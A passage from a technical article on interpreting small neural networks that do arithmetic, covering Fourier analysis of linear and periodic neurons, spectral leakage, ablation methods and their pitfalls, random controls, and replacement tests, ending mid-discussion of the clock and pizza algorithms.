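The last term is the same for every answer, so it does not affect the prediction. A neuron with activation $d$ and output weights $2c$, together with a fixed $-c^2$ for each answer, gives a score that peaks at $c=d$. The peak is very broad. An answer that is off by 1 scores 1 point below the peak, and an answer that is off by 46 scores 2,116 points below it. So it would make sense for the line to give the rough size of the answer and for the waves to pick out the exact number. This reading of the network is plausible, but Anders did not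 measure it.

The linear neurons have smooth output columns. Neuron 10 suppresses low answers and boosts high ones, while neuron 17 boosts both ends of the range and suppresses the middle. The Fourier transform of the neuron-logit map has a fourth peak, at 0.01 cycles per token, which Anders links to the linear features.

### Why a line looks like a slow wave

A wave at 0.01 cycles per token completes one cycle over the 100 answers, so it is the slowest wave that the transform can detect. A straight line also produces a peak at this frequency. Subtraction does not wrap round at 99, so a line that rises from 0 to 99 never returns to its starting value. The transform represents this line as a sum of waves that do return to their starting values, and the slowest wave makes up most of that sum.

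To see how much, rescale the range so that $u$ runs from 0 to 1, and take the line $u-\tfrac12$, which averages zero. Its cosine components are all zero. The sine component with $k$ cycles is

$$2\int_0^1\left(u-\tfrac12\right)\sin(2\pi ku)\,du=-\frac{1}{\pi k}$$

A sine of height $h$ has variance $h^2/2$, so this component has variance $1/(2\pi^2k^2)$. The line's own variance is $1/12$. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the variance at $k$ cycles:

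$$\frac{1/(2\pi^2k^2)}{1/12}=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

For $k=1$ this is $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%. The shares for all $k$ add up to 100%, because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$.

Other smooth shapes also have their largest component there:

| Shape over the range | Share at one cycle | Two cycles | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Half a wave, from peak to trough | 72% | 12% | 5% |
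| Parabola with its lowest point in the middle | 92% | 6% | 1% |
| One complete wave | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The peak at 0.01 is therefore consistent with linear output weights but does not prove that they are linear. Neuron 17's column is high at both ends, so it cannot be a straight line. The next two frequencies distinguish a line from a wave better than the peak does, because they contain 22% of a line's variance and none of a true wave's.

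A purely periodic neuron can also look mostly linear, because a straight line explains 61% of the variance of a sine that completes one cycle over the range. A line explains none of the variance of the corresponding cosine, so the result depends on the phase. The overlap shrinks for faster waves, and at 33 cycles a line explains less than 0.1% of the variance. The subtraction network's three main frequencies are all high enough to separate cleanly from the slope.

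Slow waves also appear in later work on large language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the internal representation of a number $a$ as a combination of $a$ itself and waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This supports the general idea that networks represent numbers with a line and waves together, although it does not test this subtraction network. Its researchers were cautious about low frequencies, but kept the period of 100 because that component was large and because people write numbers in base 10. A line alone would also make that component large over the numbers 0 to 99. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) sorts addition neurons in Llama, a family of language models, by period, including periods of 50 and 100. If the inputs there cover only about a hundred numbers, it is worth checking whether a line could account for those slow waves too.

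### Frequencies between the steps of the transform

The discrete Fourier transform has one slot, called a bin, for each whole number of cycles. A wave that repeats every three tokens completes 33⅓ cycles over 100 tokens, so it has no bin of its own. About 68% of its variance appears at 33 cycles, 17% at 34 and 4% at 32, with the rest spread more thinly over other bins. This is called spectral leakage. For a wave that lies $\delta$ bins away from a given bin, the share that appears there is approximately

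$$\left(\frac{\sin\pi\delta}{\pi\delta}\right)^2$$

In modular addition the inputs wrap round, which favours waves that complete a whole number of cycles. Ordinary subtraction has no such constraint, so a peak reported at 0.33 could come from a wave of period three.

Feet can also have a different cause. If a wave's height varies slowly over the range, its power spreads to the bins on either side, because

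$$\cos(\omega x)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi x}{100}\right)=\tfrac12\cos\!\left(\left(\omega+\tfrac{2\pi}{100}\right)x\right)+\tfrac12\cos\!\left(\left(\omega-\tfrac{2\pi}{100}\right)x\right)$$

Anders based the extra terms in the head fits on this identity, which engineers use in the Hann window, a standard way to fade a signal in and out. The relative sizes of the feet help to distinguish the two causes. A varying height, as in the identity, gives two equal feet, while a frequency between bins usually makes one foot larger than the other.

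Plots of fast waves can also mislead. At whole numbers $x$, a wave of 0.48 cycles per token equals $(-1)^x\cos(0.04\pi x)$, so it flips sign at nearly every step while its height appears to grow and shrink every 25 tokens. The plot looks like beats between two frequencies, although the wave has only one.

### Fitting both parts together

The following steps separate the line from the waves in a network like this one.

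1. **Choose inputs on which a single formula applies.** For the absolute difference, use the larger and smaller number in place of $a$ and $b$, or keep only the questions with $a\ge b$.
2. **Fit a line and subtract it.** Give $x$ and $y$ separate slopes and check whether they are equal and opposite. Anders describes neuron 10 as affecting the logits when $a$ and $b$ are both large. A line in $x-y$ cannot do that, since it has the same value for 95 − 90 and 10 − 5.
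3. **Transform the remainder.** It is best to do this on each head's list of 100 contributions. With only the pairs where $a\ge b$, the rows have different lengths and the waves are no longer exactly uncorrelated.
4. **Refine the frequencies.** If a peak has strong feet, let the frequency vary between bins, and separately try a wave of varying height.
5. **Fit the line and the waves again, all at once.** The first line may have absorbed part of a slow wave. For a neuron that is exactly one cycle of a sine, step 2 attributes 61% of the variance to a line that isn't there. The joint fit can correct this by giving the line a slope of zero.
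6. **Report the share of variance for each part.** Remove the line from the joint fit, refit the rest, and note how far the fraction of variance explained falls. Then do the same for the waves. If the two falls add up to much less than the full fit explains, the parts overlap and the data cannot fully separate them.
7. **Compare the models on numbers left out of the fit.** Leaving out random pairs is too easy a test, because the remaining pairs still contain every number. Leave out some numbers altogether, with every pair that contains them. To distinguish a line from a slow wave, leave out a whole block, such as 80 to 99. The line keeps going in the same direction, while the wave turns back.

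### Shares of variance instead of classes

For a neuron that follows the pre-activation formula with fast waves, the shares are easy to estimate. The variance of $x-y$ over all questions is about 556, so the line contributes $556m^2$ and the waves contribute $(A_1^2+A_2^2)/2$. Here are four invented neurons with the same slope, 0.02, and two waves of equal height:

| Height of each wave | Share of the line | Share of the waves |
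|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.45 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 53% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 82% |

A rule that classifies each neuron by its larger part would label the second neuron linear and the third periodic, although they are almost the same. The slope rule from the sign study would classify all four neurons as linear if it used the slope $m$ from this formula.

The smaller part may also matter more for a particular output. In the first neuron, the waves account for only 15% of the variance, but they could help decide between 30 and 31, where the line is nearly useless. Removing "the linear neurons" would remove those waves too. A more precise experiment would keep every neuron and delete only the line or only the waves from its fitted pre-activation. If the line gives the rough size and the waves give the exact number, deleting the waves should cause many near misses, while deleting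 the line should cause mistakes as large as 46.

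## Testing importance by ablation

A good fit shows what a neuron computes, but the network may not use the neuron's output. The usual way to check is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with another value. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, and a poor choice can make a useless neuron look essential.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Let $h(x)$ be a neuron's activation on the input $x$, and $\bar h$ its average over the inputs. Zero ablation puts 0 in place of $h(x)$, and mean ablation puts $\bar h$ there. Researchers also use two other replacements:

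- Resample ablation uses $h(x')$, the neuron's activation on another input $x'$ drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant harms performance least. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed it and find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

All four remove the same information, because the new value no longer depends on $x$, but they differ in what else they change. Zero ablation also removes the neuron's average contribution, which the rest of the network has adjusted to. Mean ablation keeps that average, but it may be a value the neuron never takes. Resample ablation uses only real values, though most of them come from a different arithmetic problem than the one being tested.

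When the network simply adds $h$ to its output, we can calculate the damage exactly. The average squared error after replacing $h$ with a constant $c$ is

$$\overline{(h-c)^2}=\mathrm{Var}(h)+(\bar h-c)^2$$

Mean ablation therefore produces a mean squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(h)$, zero ablation produces $\mathrm{Var}(h)+\bar h^2$, and resample ablation produces $2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)$ on average. The first $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ comes from losing the information, and anything beyond it is a side effect of the replacement. Li and Janson make the same distinction for networks in general, calling the loss of information "deletion" and the side effect "spoofing", because the new value can give later parts of the network wrong information about the input.

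### The |a − b| network under each ablation

The hand-built network for $|a-b|$ has few enough inputs to check all of this. Its output is $h_1+h_2+h_3-5$, where $h_1$ is $a-b$ when that is positive, $h_2$ is $b-a$ when that is positive, and $h_3$ is always 5. An answer counts as right if the output rounds to $|a-b|$, and the squared error uses the output before rounding. These are the results over the 100 pairs of digits:

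| Ablation | Right answers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| h3 set to zero | 0% | 25 |
| h3 set to its mean, or resampled | 100% | 0 |
| h1 set to zero | 55% | 8.25 |
| h1 set to its mean, 1.65 | 8% | 5.53 |
| h1 resampled | 33% | 11.06 |
| h1 and h2 both set to their means | 14% | 5.61 |

$h_3$ carries no information about $a$ or $b$, and mean ablation correctly gives it an importance of zero. Under zero ablation, however, it looks like the most important neuron in the network, because every answer is too low by 5 without it. Zero ablation can overstate the importance of any near-constant neuron with a large average in this way. This effect may also have contributed to the very low accuracy that Anders measured after zeroing 270 neurons in the subtraction network.

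Setting $h_1$ to zero leaves far more answers right than setting it to its mean, yet causes a larger squared error. Zero is the correct value on the 55 pairs where $a$ is no larger than $b$, so those answers stay right. On the other pairs the network outputs 0, which is wrong by 9 for 9 − 0. Using the mean reduces those large errors, but it also adds 1.65 to the output on the 55 pairs that zero leaves right. After rounding, only the eight pairs with $a-b=2$ give the right answer.

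The best constant for optimal ablation also depends on the performance measure. It is the mean, 1.65, for squared error and any number between −0.5 and 0.5 for accuracy.

The last row of the table shows that accuracy can be misleading. Ablating $h_2$ as well as $h_1$ raises accuracy from 8% to 14%, even though the output no longer depends on the input. The output is always 3.3, which rounds to 3, and 14 of the 100 pairs differ by 3.

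### Which ablation does least damage in trained networks

Most comparisons come from language models and image classifiers. Li and Janson tested single attention heads and MLP blocks in the language model GPT-2 small, on sentences where it has to supply the correct one of two names. They measured damage as the loss relative to the model's own original predictions. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their account, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value. A random replacement can't do less damage on average than the best constant, which optimal ablation uses, because its average loss is an average over the losses from different constants.

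Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared methods on individual neurons. They added "peak ablation", which uses the neuron's most common value. These are the accuracies of three text models after ablating a random half of the neurons in their attention heads:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
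| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Values from random inputs | 26–30% | 18–27% | 16–25% |

The first three replacements differ little because most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero, so their mean, their most common value and zero nearly coincide. But ReLU activations are never negative, so any ReLU neuron that is ever active has a mean above zero. Resampling probably also looks worse here than it would in an arithmetic network, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from nonsense inputs such as random characters. In an arithmetic network, the other input would be another valid sum.

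For whole circuits, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive. More components had to be kept to maintain performance when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means.

However, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The behaviour of $h_1$ suggests a possible reason. Their units also used ReLU, and if a unit is off on most inputs, zero is its normal value and substituting the mean adds a false signal. No ablation is always the mildest, so it makes sense to run at least two and investigate any neuron for which their results differ.

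### Removal tests and keep-only tests

A removal test and a keep-only test on the same set of neurons can each miss what the other finds. If the replacement values do no harm of their own, the combinations mean roughly this:

| Removing the set | Keeping only the set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does damage | Preserves the behaviour | The set does the job, and nothing outside it can take over |
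| Does little | Preserves the behaviour | The set can do the job, but so can other neurons |
| Does damage | Does not preserve it | The set does a necessary part of the job |
| Does little | Does not preserve it | The set is irrelevant, or a partial duplicate of other neurons |

The second row matters in practice. One of Kruthoff's networks still carried 57% of the time without the selected neurons, but a keep-only test might have shown that those neurons were enough for carrying.

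Both tests are easier to pass with a large set, and the whole layer passes both trivially. A result is therefore informative only relative to the size of the set. The smallest set that passes one test can be very different from the smallest set that passes the other.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, give figures for both in networks that add modulo 31. The networks have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and the ablations apply to the first. Some networks had ordinary training with the Adam optimiser. In others, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights at every step so that all neurons received an equally strong learning signal. Both kinds of network learned the same method, with sines and cosines, but spread it over different numbers of neurons:

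| Measure | Ordinary training | Equalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most harmful first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Neurons left when a greedy search has pruned as many as it can at 90% accuracy | 65 | 96 |
| Effective count, from output weights | 154 | 254 |
| Effective count, from the effect of removing each neuron | 108 | 205 |

The effective count in the last two rows summarises a list of sizes $a_j$ without needing a threshold:

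$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four neurons with sizes 3, 3, 0 and 0 give 36/18 = 2, while four with sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 36/12 = 3.

An ordinary network can lose 191 well-chosen neurons and still get 90% of unseen sums right, but losing a different 23 ruins its accuracy. There are at least four defensible counts of its important neurons, ranging from 23 to 154. Changing only the training method raises all four counts, by between 48% and 165%, so the number of important neurons depends partly on how the network was trained.

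### Why one neuron at a time is not enough

The simplest experiment is to ablate each neuron separately and rank the neurons by how much the network's performance drops. This fails when several neurons do the same job. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the right answer's logit, bringing it to 10, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 5.5. Ablating up to four of the ten changes no prediction, so ablating them one at a time gives each an importance of zero when performance is measured by accuracy. Yet ablating any five makes every answer wrong.

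Loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If there are only two possible answers, ablating one of the ten neurons raises the loss from 0.011 to 0.030. But this increase still doesn't predict what happens at the fifth neuron.

The one-hidden-layer network for addition modulo 23 has this kind of redundancy. He and colleagues found that its 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies, which makes about 46 neurons per frequency, and that all of them have weights of similar size, so no single neuron dominates. Each neuron alone is a poor adder. With squared pre-activations in place of ReLU, the signal and the two noise terms in a neuron's contribution to the logit of answer $j$ combine into

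$$2\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\right)\left[1+\cos(w(x+y)+2\phi)\right]\cos(wj+2\phi)$$

Only the last factor depends on $j$, and it does not contain $x$ or $y$, so the neuron raises the scores of the same answers on every question. The inputs only change the strength of this effect. For a neuron of frequency 1 whose output weights peak at 4, the effect is strongest when the right answer is 4. When the right answer is 10, the factor in square brackets is still 47% of its maximum, so the neuron may well raise the score of the wrong answer quite strongly.

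Other neurons of the same frequency peak elsewhere, so the pushes toward wrong answers cancel when the phases are evenly spread. He et al. call this majority voting. They also found that networks with all the frequencies and evenly spread phases had a larger gap between the right logit and the wrong ones than networks with the same number of neurons but fewer frequencies or unevenly spread phases.

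We can use the formula to predict what ablation will do. A group of 46 evenly spread neurons adds 46 units to the right answer, if we ignore the factor in $x-y$ that they all share. Removing the neuron that contributes most to that answer lowers this to 42, which will rarely change a prediction.

The effect of removing 23 of the 46 neurons depends on which 23 are removed. If you remove every second neuron around the circle, the remaining phases are still even, and the group adds 23 units to the right answer with no bias. If you remove all the neurons with peaks in one half of the circle, the signal is still about 23 units, but the remaining neurons also add a fixed wave of about 29 units that favours the middle of their own half, so that frequency favours roughly the same answers whatever the question is. No ranking of individual neurons would reveal this difference, because the neurons in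 the two sets are equally good. In networks like this, the natural unit to ablate is the whole frequency group.

### Removing neurons in order

When neurons have a score, such as a periodicity score, a single cut-off tests only one set of neurons. Sweeping the cut-off over its whole range shows how accuracy changes as the set grows. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, using 128 networks trained to compose permutations of five items, that is, to apply one reordering and then another.

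Their score, coset concentration, measures how well blocks of permutations account for a neuron's values. A subgroup $H$ is a set of permutations that is closed under composition, and its cosets are shifted copies of it that divide all the permutations into blocks of equal size. For example, the even permutations form one block and the odd ones form another. If $f$ is the part of a neuron's pre-activation that comes from one of the two permutations, then

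$$C_H(f)=\frac{\text{sum of the variances of }f\text{ within each coset of }H}{\text{variance of }f\text{ over all permutations}}$$

Low values are good. Suppose there are six permutations, and $f$ is 1.2, 1 and 0.8 on the even ones and −1.2, −1 and −0.8 on the odd ones. The variance within each block is 0.027 and the total variance is 1.027, so $C_H$ is about 0.05. A neuron that took exactly one value per block would score 0. Stander and colleagues looked for the subgroup that gave each neuron its lowest score. (The subgroup containing only the identity has to be left out, because its blocks contain one permutation each and every neuron would score 0.)

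They then removed all neurons at or above a threshold and measured accuracy again:

| Neurons removed | Effect over the 128 networks |
|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more | No change in 126 networks; the other two fell to 99% and 98% |
| Score of 0.00001 or more | The median network loses 24 of its 128 neurons; at least three quarters of networks stay at 100% |
| Score of 0.000001 or more | The weakest quarter of networks begins to lose accuracy |
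| Score of 0.0000001 or more | The median network loses 42 neurons and stays at 100%; many others collapse |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. More than 99.2% of all neurons scored below 1, so this threshold removes about one neuron per network on average, and most networks could probably spare any one neuron. The second and fourth rows are more informative, although it would help to know what happens after removing 24 or 42 neurons at random.

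A neuron with a score of 0.000001 already follows its blocks almost perfectly, so the threshold in the last row removes good coset neurons. The collapse in that row is therefore not evidence against the coset account.

Stander and colleagues also removed neurons in the opposite order, starting with the lowest scores. They concluded that the cleanest coset neurons account for most of each network's performance. Testing both orders is much more convincing than testing one, because if removing high-scoring and low-scoring neurons did equal damage, the score would not indicate importance. Doshi and colleagues ranked neurons by inverse participation ratio and also removed them from both ends, so their results are persuasive for the same reason.

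Even a perfect ablation sweep doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier concluded that the same kind of network multiplies matrices that represent the permutations. Stander and colleagues favor an account based on cosets, but they accept that the ablation evidence fits both accounts, since both identify neurons that matter. To distinguish the two, they replaced the neurons' ReLU activation with the absolute value instead of removing neurons. The average loss fell from $2.0\cdot10^{-6}$ to $3.7\cdot10^{-13}$. The coset account explains this improvement, and they argue that one would not have expected it from the matrix account.

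### Random controls

A removal test always needs a comparison, because removing enough of anything will eventually break a network. Sager and colleagues provide a good example, with frequencies as the units. Their networks have 15 possible frequencies. They ranked these by their strength in the first layer's input weights, then either kept or removed the top $k$ in every neuron at once. As a control they did the same with $k$ frequencies drawn at random, with 20 draws for each of five networks. These are the accuracies on unseen sums after ordinary training:

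| k | Keep the top k | Keep k at random | Remove the top k | Remove k at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 2% | 27% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

Keeping the top ten frequencies gives perfect accuracy, but keeping ten random ones as a control already gives 76%, so much of that result comes from keeping two thirds of the frequencies. The benefit of ranking is clearest at $k=6$, where the top frequencies give 86% and random ones give 40%. In every network and for every $k$ from 2 to 14, keeping the top frequencies gave higher accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing the top frequencies lowered accuracy more.

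Random sets of neurons include many that do almost nothing, a problem that random sets of frequencies mostly avoid. After ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in these networks had output weights below a tenth of the average, so a random set of 60 would include about 20 of them. Removing that set would have a mild effect, and almost any deliberate selection would look more important by comparison. A fairer control would use neurons with output weights similar to those of the selected neurons, or at least exclude the ones that do almost nothing. Swaroop's finding that low-periodicity ReLU neurons could be zeroed with almost no effect needs the same kind of control, because those neurons also had smaller output weights.

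### Does selectivity predict the damage?

It is tempting to assume that a neuron with a clear, recognisable response must matter more than a messy one. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in 2018. For each neuron, they compared its average activation $\mu_{max}$ on the class it responded to most with its average $\mu_{-max}$ on all the other classes:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

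A neuron's selectivity score is 1 if it is active for only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all classes. Units were then ablated one at a time, and their ranking by selectivity was compared with their ranking by damage using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.095, close to zero, in a network that reads handwritten digits. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage.

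Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, showed that the result depends on whether neurons are compared across the whole network or within one layer. They removed neurons cumulatively because they expected redundancy to hide the effect of removing any one. Across a whole network, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. In the digit network, removing the neurons least informative about the class even did more harm than removing random ones. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, the more selective and informative neurons did matter more.

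Amjad and colleagues point out that these results are compatible because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in later layers tend to be more selective, while Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage. Pooling the layers therefore mixes unselective neurons that matter a lot with selective ones that matter less, so scores and ablation effects should be compared within one layer.

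Even within a layer, selectivity for one answer would be a bad criterion for modular addition. Take a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is $\cos(wx+\phi)+\cos(wy+\phi)$. For a large $p$, its average activation over all the sums with a given answer varies as the size of a cosine, from 0 to 1 in suitable units, with an average of $2/\pi$. Its selectivity is therefore about

$$\frac{1-2/\pi}{1+2/\pi}\approx0.22$$

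Every ideal neuron gets this same low score, whatever its frequency, while a neuron that has memorised a single sum is active for only one answer and gets a perfect 1. Ranking by this score would put memorising neurons above the ones that add. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and a wave is a feature in this sense. The evidence that a neuron's periodic shape predicts the damage from removing it comes from the ordered removals in arithmetic networks, and the relationship has to be checked again in each new network.

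Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation tests whether a trained network uses its selective neurons, not whether the network had to learn them to perform well. They studied the second question by penalizing selectivity during training. The timing may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity in the first epochs impairs learning. A finished network could therefore tolerate the loss of neurons that were useful earlier in training.

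### What to report

Readers need the following details to judge an ablation result:

1. The output, the inputs and the measure. Give accuracy together with loss or squared error, and say whether the comparison is with the right answers or with the intact network's own predictions. The two differ when the intact network makes mistakes.
2. The replacement value, and where it goes in. Averaging the pre-activation and averaging the activation are different experiments. The pre-activation of $h_1$ averages 0, so putting in that average before ReLU gives zero ablation, while averaging after ReLU gives 1.65. In a transformer, take the average separately at each token position.
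3. The results of both zero and mean ablation. If they differ a lot, list the neurons with large average activations, since those are the likely cause.
4. The size of the set, the size of the layer, and how many neurons in each are always off.
5. Both a removal test and a keep-only test on the same set.
6. The whole curve, from both ends of the ranking, if the selection used a score.
7. The spread over at least 20 random sets of the same size from the same layer, with similar output weights if possible.
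8. The wrong answers themselves. A network that always gives the same answer has lost its information about the input, while errors that are all too high by the same amount suggest that the replacement has shifted the output.
9. The number of trained networks, the optimiser and the weight decay.

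## Replacing neurons with fitted functions, and what a good fit does not show

Ablation can show that a network depends on a neuron, but not which part of the neuron's output it uses. To investigate this with a replacement test, researchers fit a function to the neuron's output, replace the output with the function's values and measure the network again. Unlike the output of an ablated neuron, these values still depend on the inputs, and the network will keep working only if they carry the information that the rest of the network uses.

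A high fraction of variance explained doesn't guarantee this. In the hand-built network for $|a-b|$, the best straight lines explain 75% of the variance in the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$h_1\approx1.65+0.5(a-b),\qquad h_2\approx1.65-0.5(a-b)$$

If we put both lines into the network, the slopes cancel and the output is 3.3 for every pair of digits, the same as if we had set both neurons to their means. The network depends on the bend that ReLU produces, which is in the 25% that the lines miss.

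### Weights, pre-activations and activations

The same network passes the test perfectly if we replace the pre-activations, because those are straight lines and ReLU still adds the bend. Replacing a pre-activation tests a description of the neuron's input. Anders replaced pre-activations in the subtraction network.

Replacing an activation tests a description of the ReLU's output, which is usually harder to fit than its input. The replacement can also already contain the sum that the network is supposed to compute. If the network still works when we substitute a function like $\cos(w(a+b))$, we learn that the output weights can use this wave, but not how the neurons compute it.

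Replacing the weights is a stricter test, because the network has to compute the values for each input instead of getting them from the researcher. It is most practical in networks with one hidden layer and no attention. In one such network, with 100 ReLU neurons and $p$ = 113, cosines can replace the weights of more than 90% of the neurons while accuracy stays above 80%. Swaroop replaced the weights of all 256 neurons in networks for addition modulo 97, and accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.98% to 99.96%.

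Layer width may explain part of this difference, since Swaroop's hand-built cosine networks were also much less accurate when they had fewer neurons.

Swaroop's result also shows that accuracy after a replacement is not enough to determine which shape the network had learned. The trained input weights look like rounded square waves, yet cosines did as well as ideal square waves, which gave 99.92% accuracy.

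### Replacing activations in a transformer

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues replaced several parts of their transformer for addition modulo 113:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 activations with their nine-term fits | 2.48 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in each activation | 5.54 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 1.19 · 10⁻⁷ |
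| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the logits with a sum of five cosines | 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ |

The first replacement raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This is strong evidence for the fits, because the loss is so small that even slight damage would noticeably raise it. The fits replace about 5.5 million activations with 3,897 coefficients, nine per neuron. But the other 79 neurons kept their real values, so the test doesn't show what those neurons compute or whether the fitted ones would be enough without them.

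The second replacement kept only the parts of each activation that follow $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%. In an ideal neuron, those parts make up only about 11% of the variance, yet they can preserve everything needed to compute the answer. The lines in the $|a-b|$ network preserve none of what is needed there, even though they explain 75% of the variance.

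The ten directions come from the neuron-logit map, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. Removing them made the loss worse than guessing uniformly. The network therefore depends on these directions, though this result doesn't show which neurons supply them.

### When a replacement beats the original

Three of the replacements in the table improved the network, probably because they removed noise. Real activations also contain waves in $a$ alone, in $b$ alone and in $a-b$, and the effects of these waves on the logits probably don't cancel completely.

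A lower loss shows that the retained part is enough to do the task. It doesn't show that the replacement describes the network more accurately, because the loss compares the replacement's answers with the correct answers rather than with the original network's. The sum of five cosines has a fifth of the original loss, yet it leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. To measure faithfulness, researchers should also compare the replacement's logits with the original network's, or count how often the two give the same answer.

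The difference becomes extreme in Swaroop's experiments with wrong training answers. Swaroop built a new network from each trained one as follows:

1. Find the dominant frequency in each neuron's input weights.
2. Read off the phases of the two input lists and the output list at that frequency.
3. Replace all three lists with ideal waves of height 1 and set the biases to zero.

These are the accuracies on unseen sums, averaged over 15 networks at each noise level:

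| Wrong training answers | Trained network | Rebuilt with cosines | Rebuilt with square input waves | Square waves, rebuilt just after memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 55% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 78% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 68% |

Swaroop concludes that the algorithm is already latent in the weights when the network has only memorised its training sums, and that later training sharpens it. As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, and the rebuilt networks were right about one time in 97, the rate expected from guessing. So the procedure doesn't create the algorithm on its own, and the frequencies and phases must come from training.

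However, the rebuilt network describes the trained network's behavior very poorly. At 30% noise, the trained network is right on 0.40% of unseen sums and the rebuilt one is wrong on 4.2%. They can agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which is at most 4.6% of unseen sums, so they give different answers on more than 95%.

Some of the accuracy also comes from the procedure, which gives every neuron the same height and removes its bias. When Swaroop used the trained heights and biases instead, the networks rebuilt just after memorisation scored only 37% to 63%. Using the trained values made little difference for finished networks.

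The trained network's 0.40% is worse than guessing, which suggests that other parts of its weights make the right answer less likely. A plausible reason is that the network gives higher scores to combinations of inputs and answers that were common in training. For a given $a$, each answer belongs to exactly one $b$, so the right answer to an unseen sum hardly ever appeared in training with that $a$ or that $b$, and the network would tend to score it lower. The rebuilt network leaves out whatever causes these errors, although that is part of what the trained network computes.

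"Latent" is a fair word if it means that the weights contain the frequencies and phases needed to build a network that adds. The experiment doesn't show that the trained network computes the sum internally and then overrides it. Nanda and colleagues had better evidence of this sort for their transformer, because they worked with its actual logits throughout training. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It began to fall before the loss on unseen sums did.
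- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and tests the network on its training sums. It rose between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still failed on unseen sums.

The network was therefore already using these waves to answer its training questions. Calculating both measures for Swaroop's noisy networks would show whether the same is true of them.

A failed replacement can also be misleading. With tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric around zero, the trained networks were right 99.6% of the time and the rebuilt ones 0.8%. This is probably because step 3 removes the biases, and a tanh network needs biases or something equivalent. If you shift both input waves by half a turn, a tanh neuron without a bias gives the opposite output, although the angle for $a+b$ is the same. Averaged over all phases, such neurons therefore produce no signal for the sum.

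### The clock and the pizza

Even when a replacement works, it may not show which algorithm produced the fitted values. The best-known case is modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers for addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, so it always gave the inputs $a$ and $b$ equal weight and could not use attention to multiply them.

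Both networks place the numbers on circles. In the clock account, the network multiplies sines and cosines to reach the point at angle $w(a+b)$. In the pizza account, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, which the neurons then double. Its distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, and the network can't tell from that point whether the sum is 8 or 10. The two accounts therefore predict different logits for the answer $c$:

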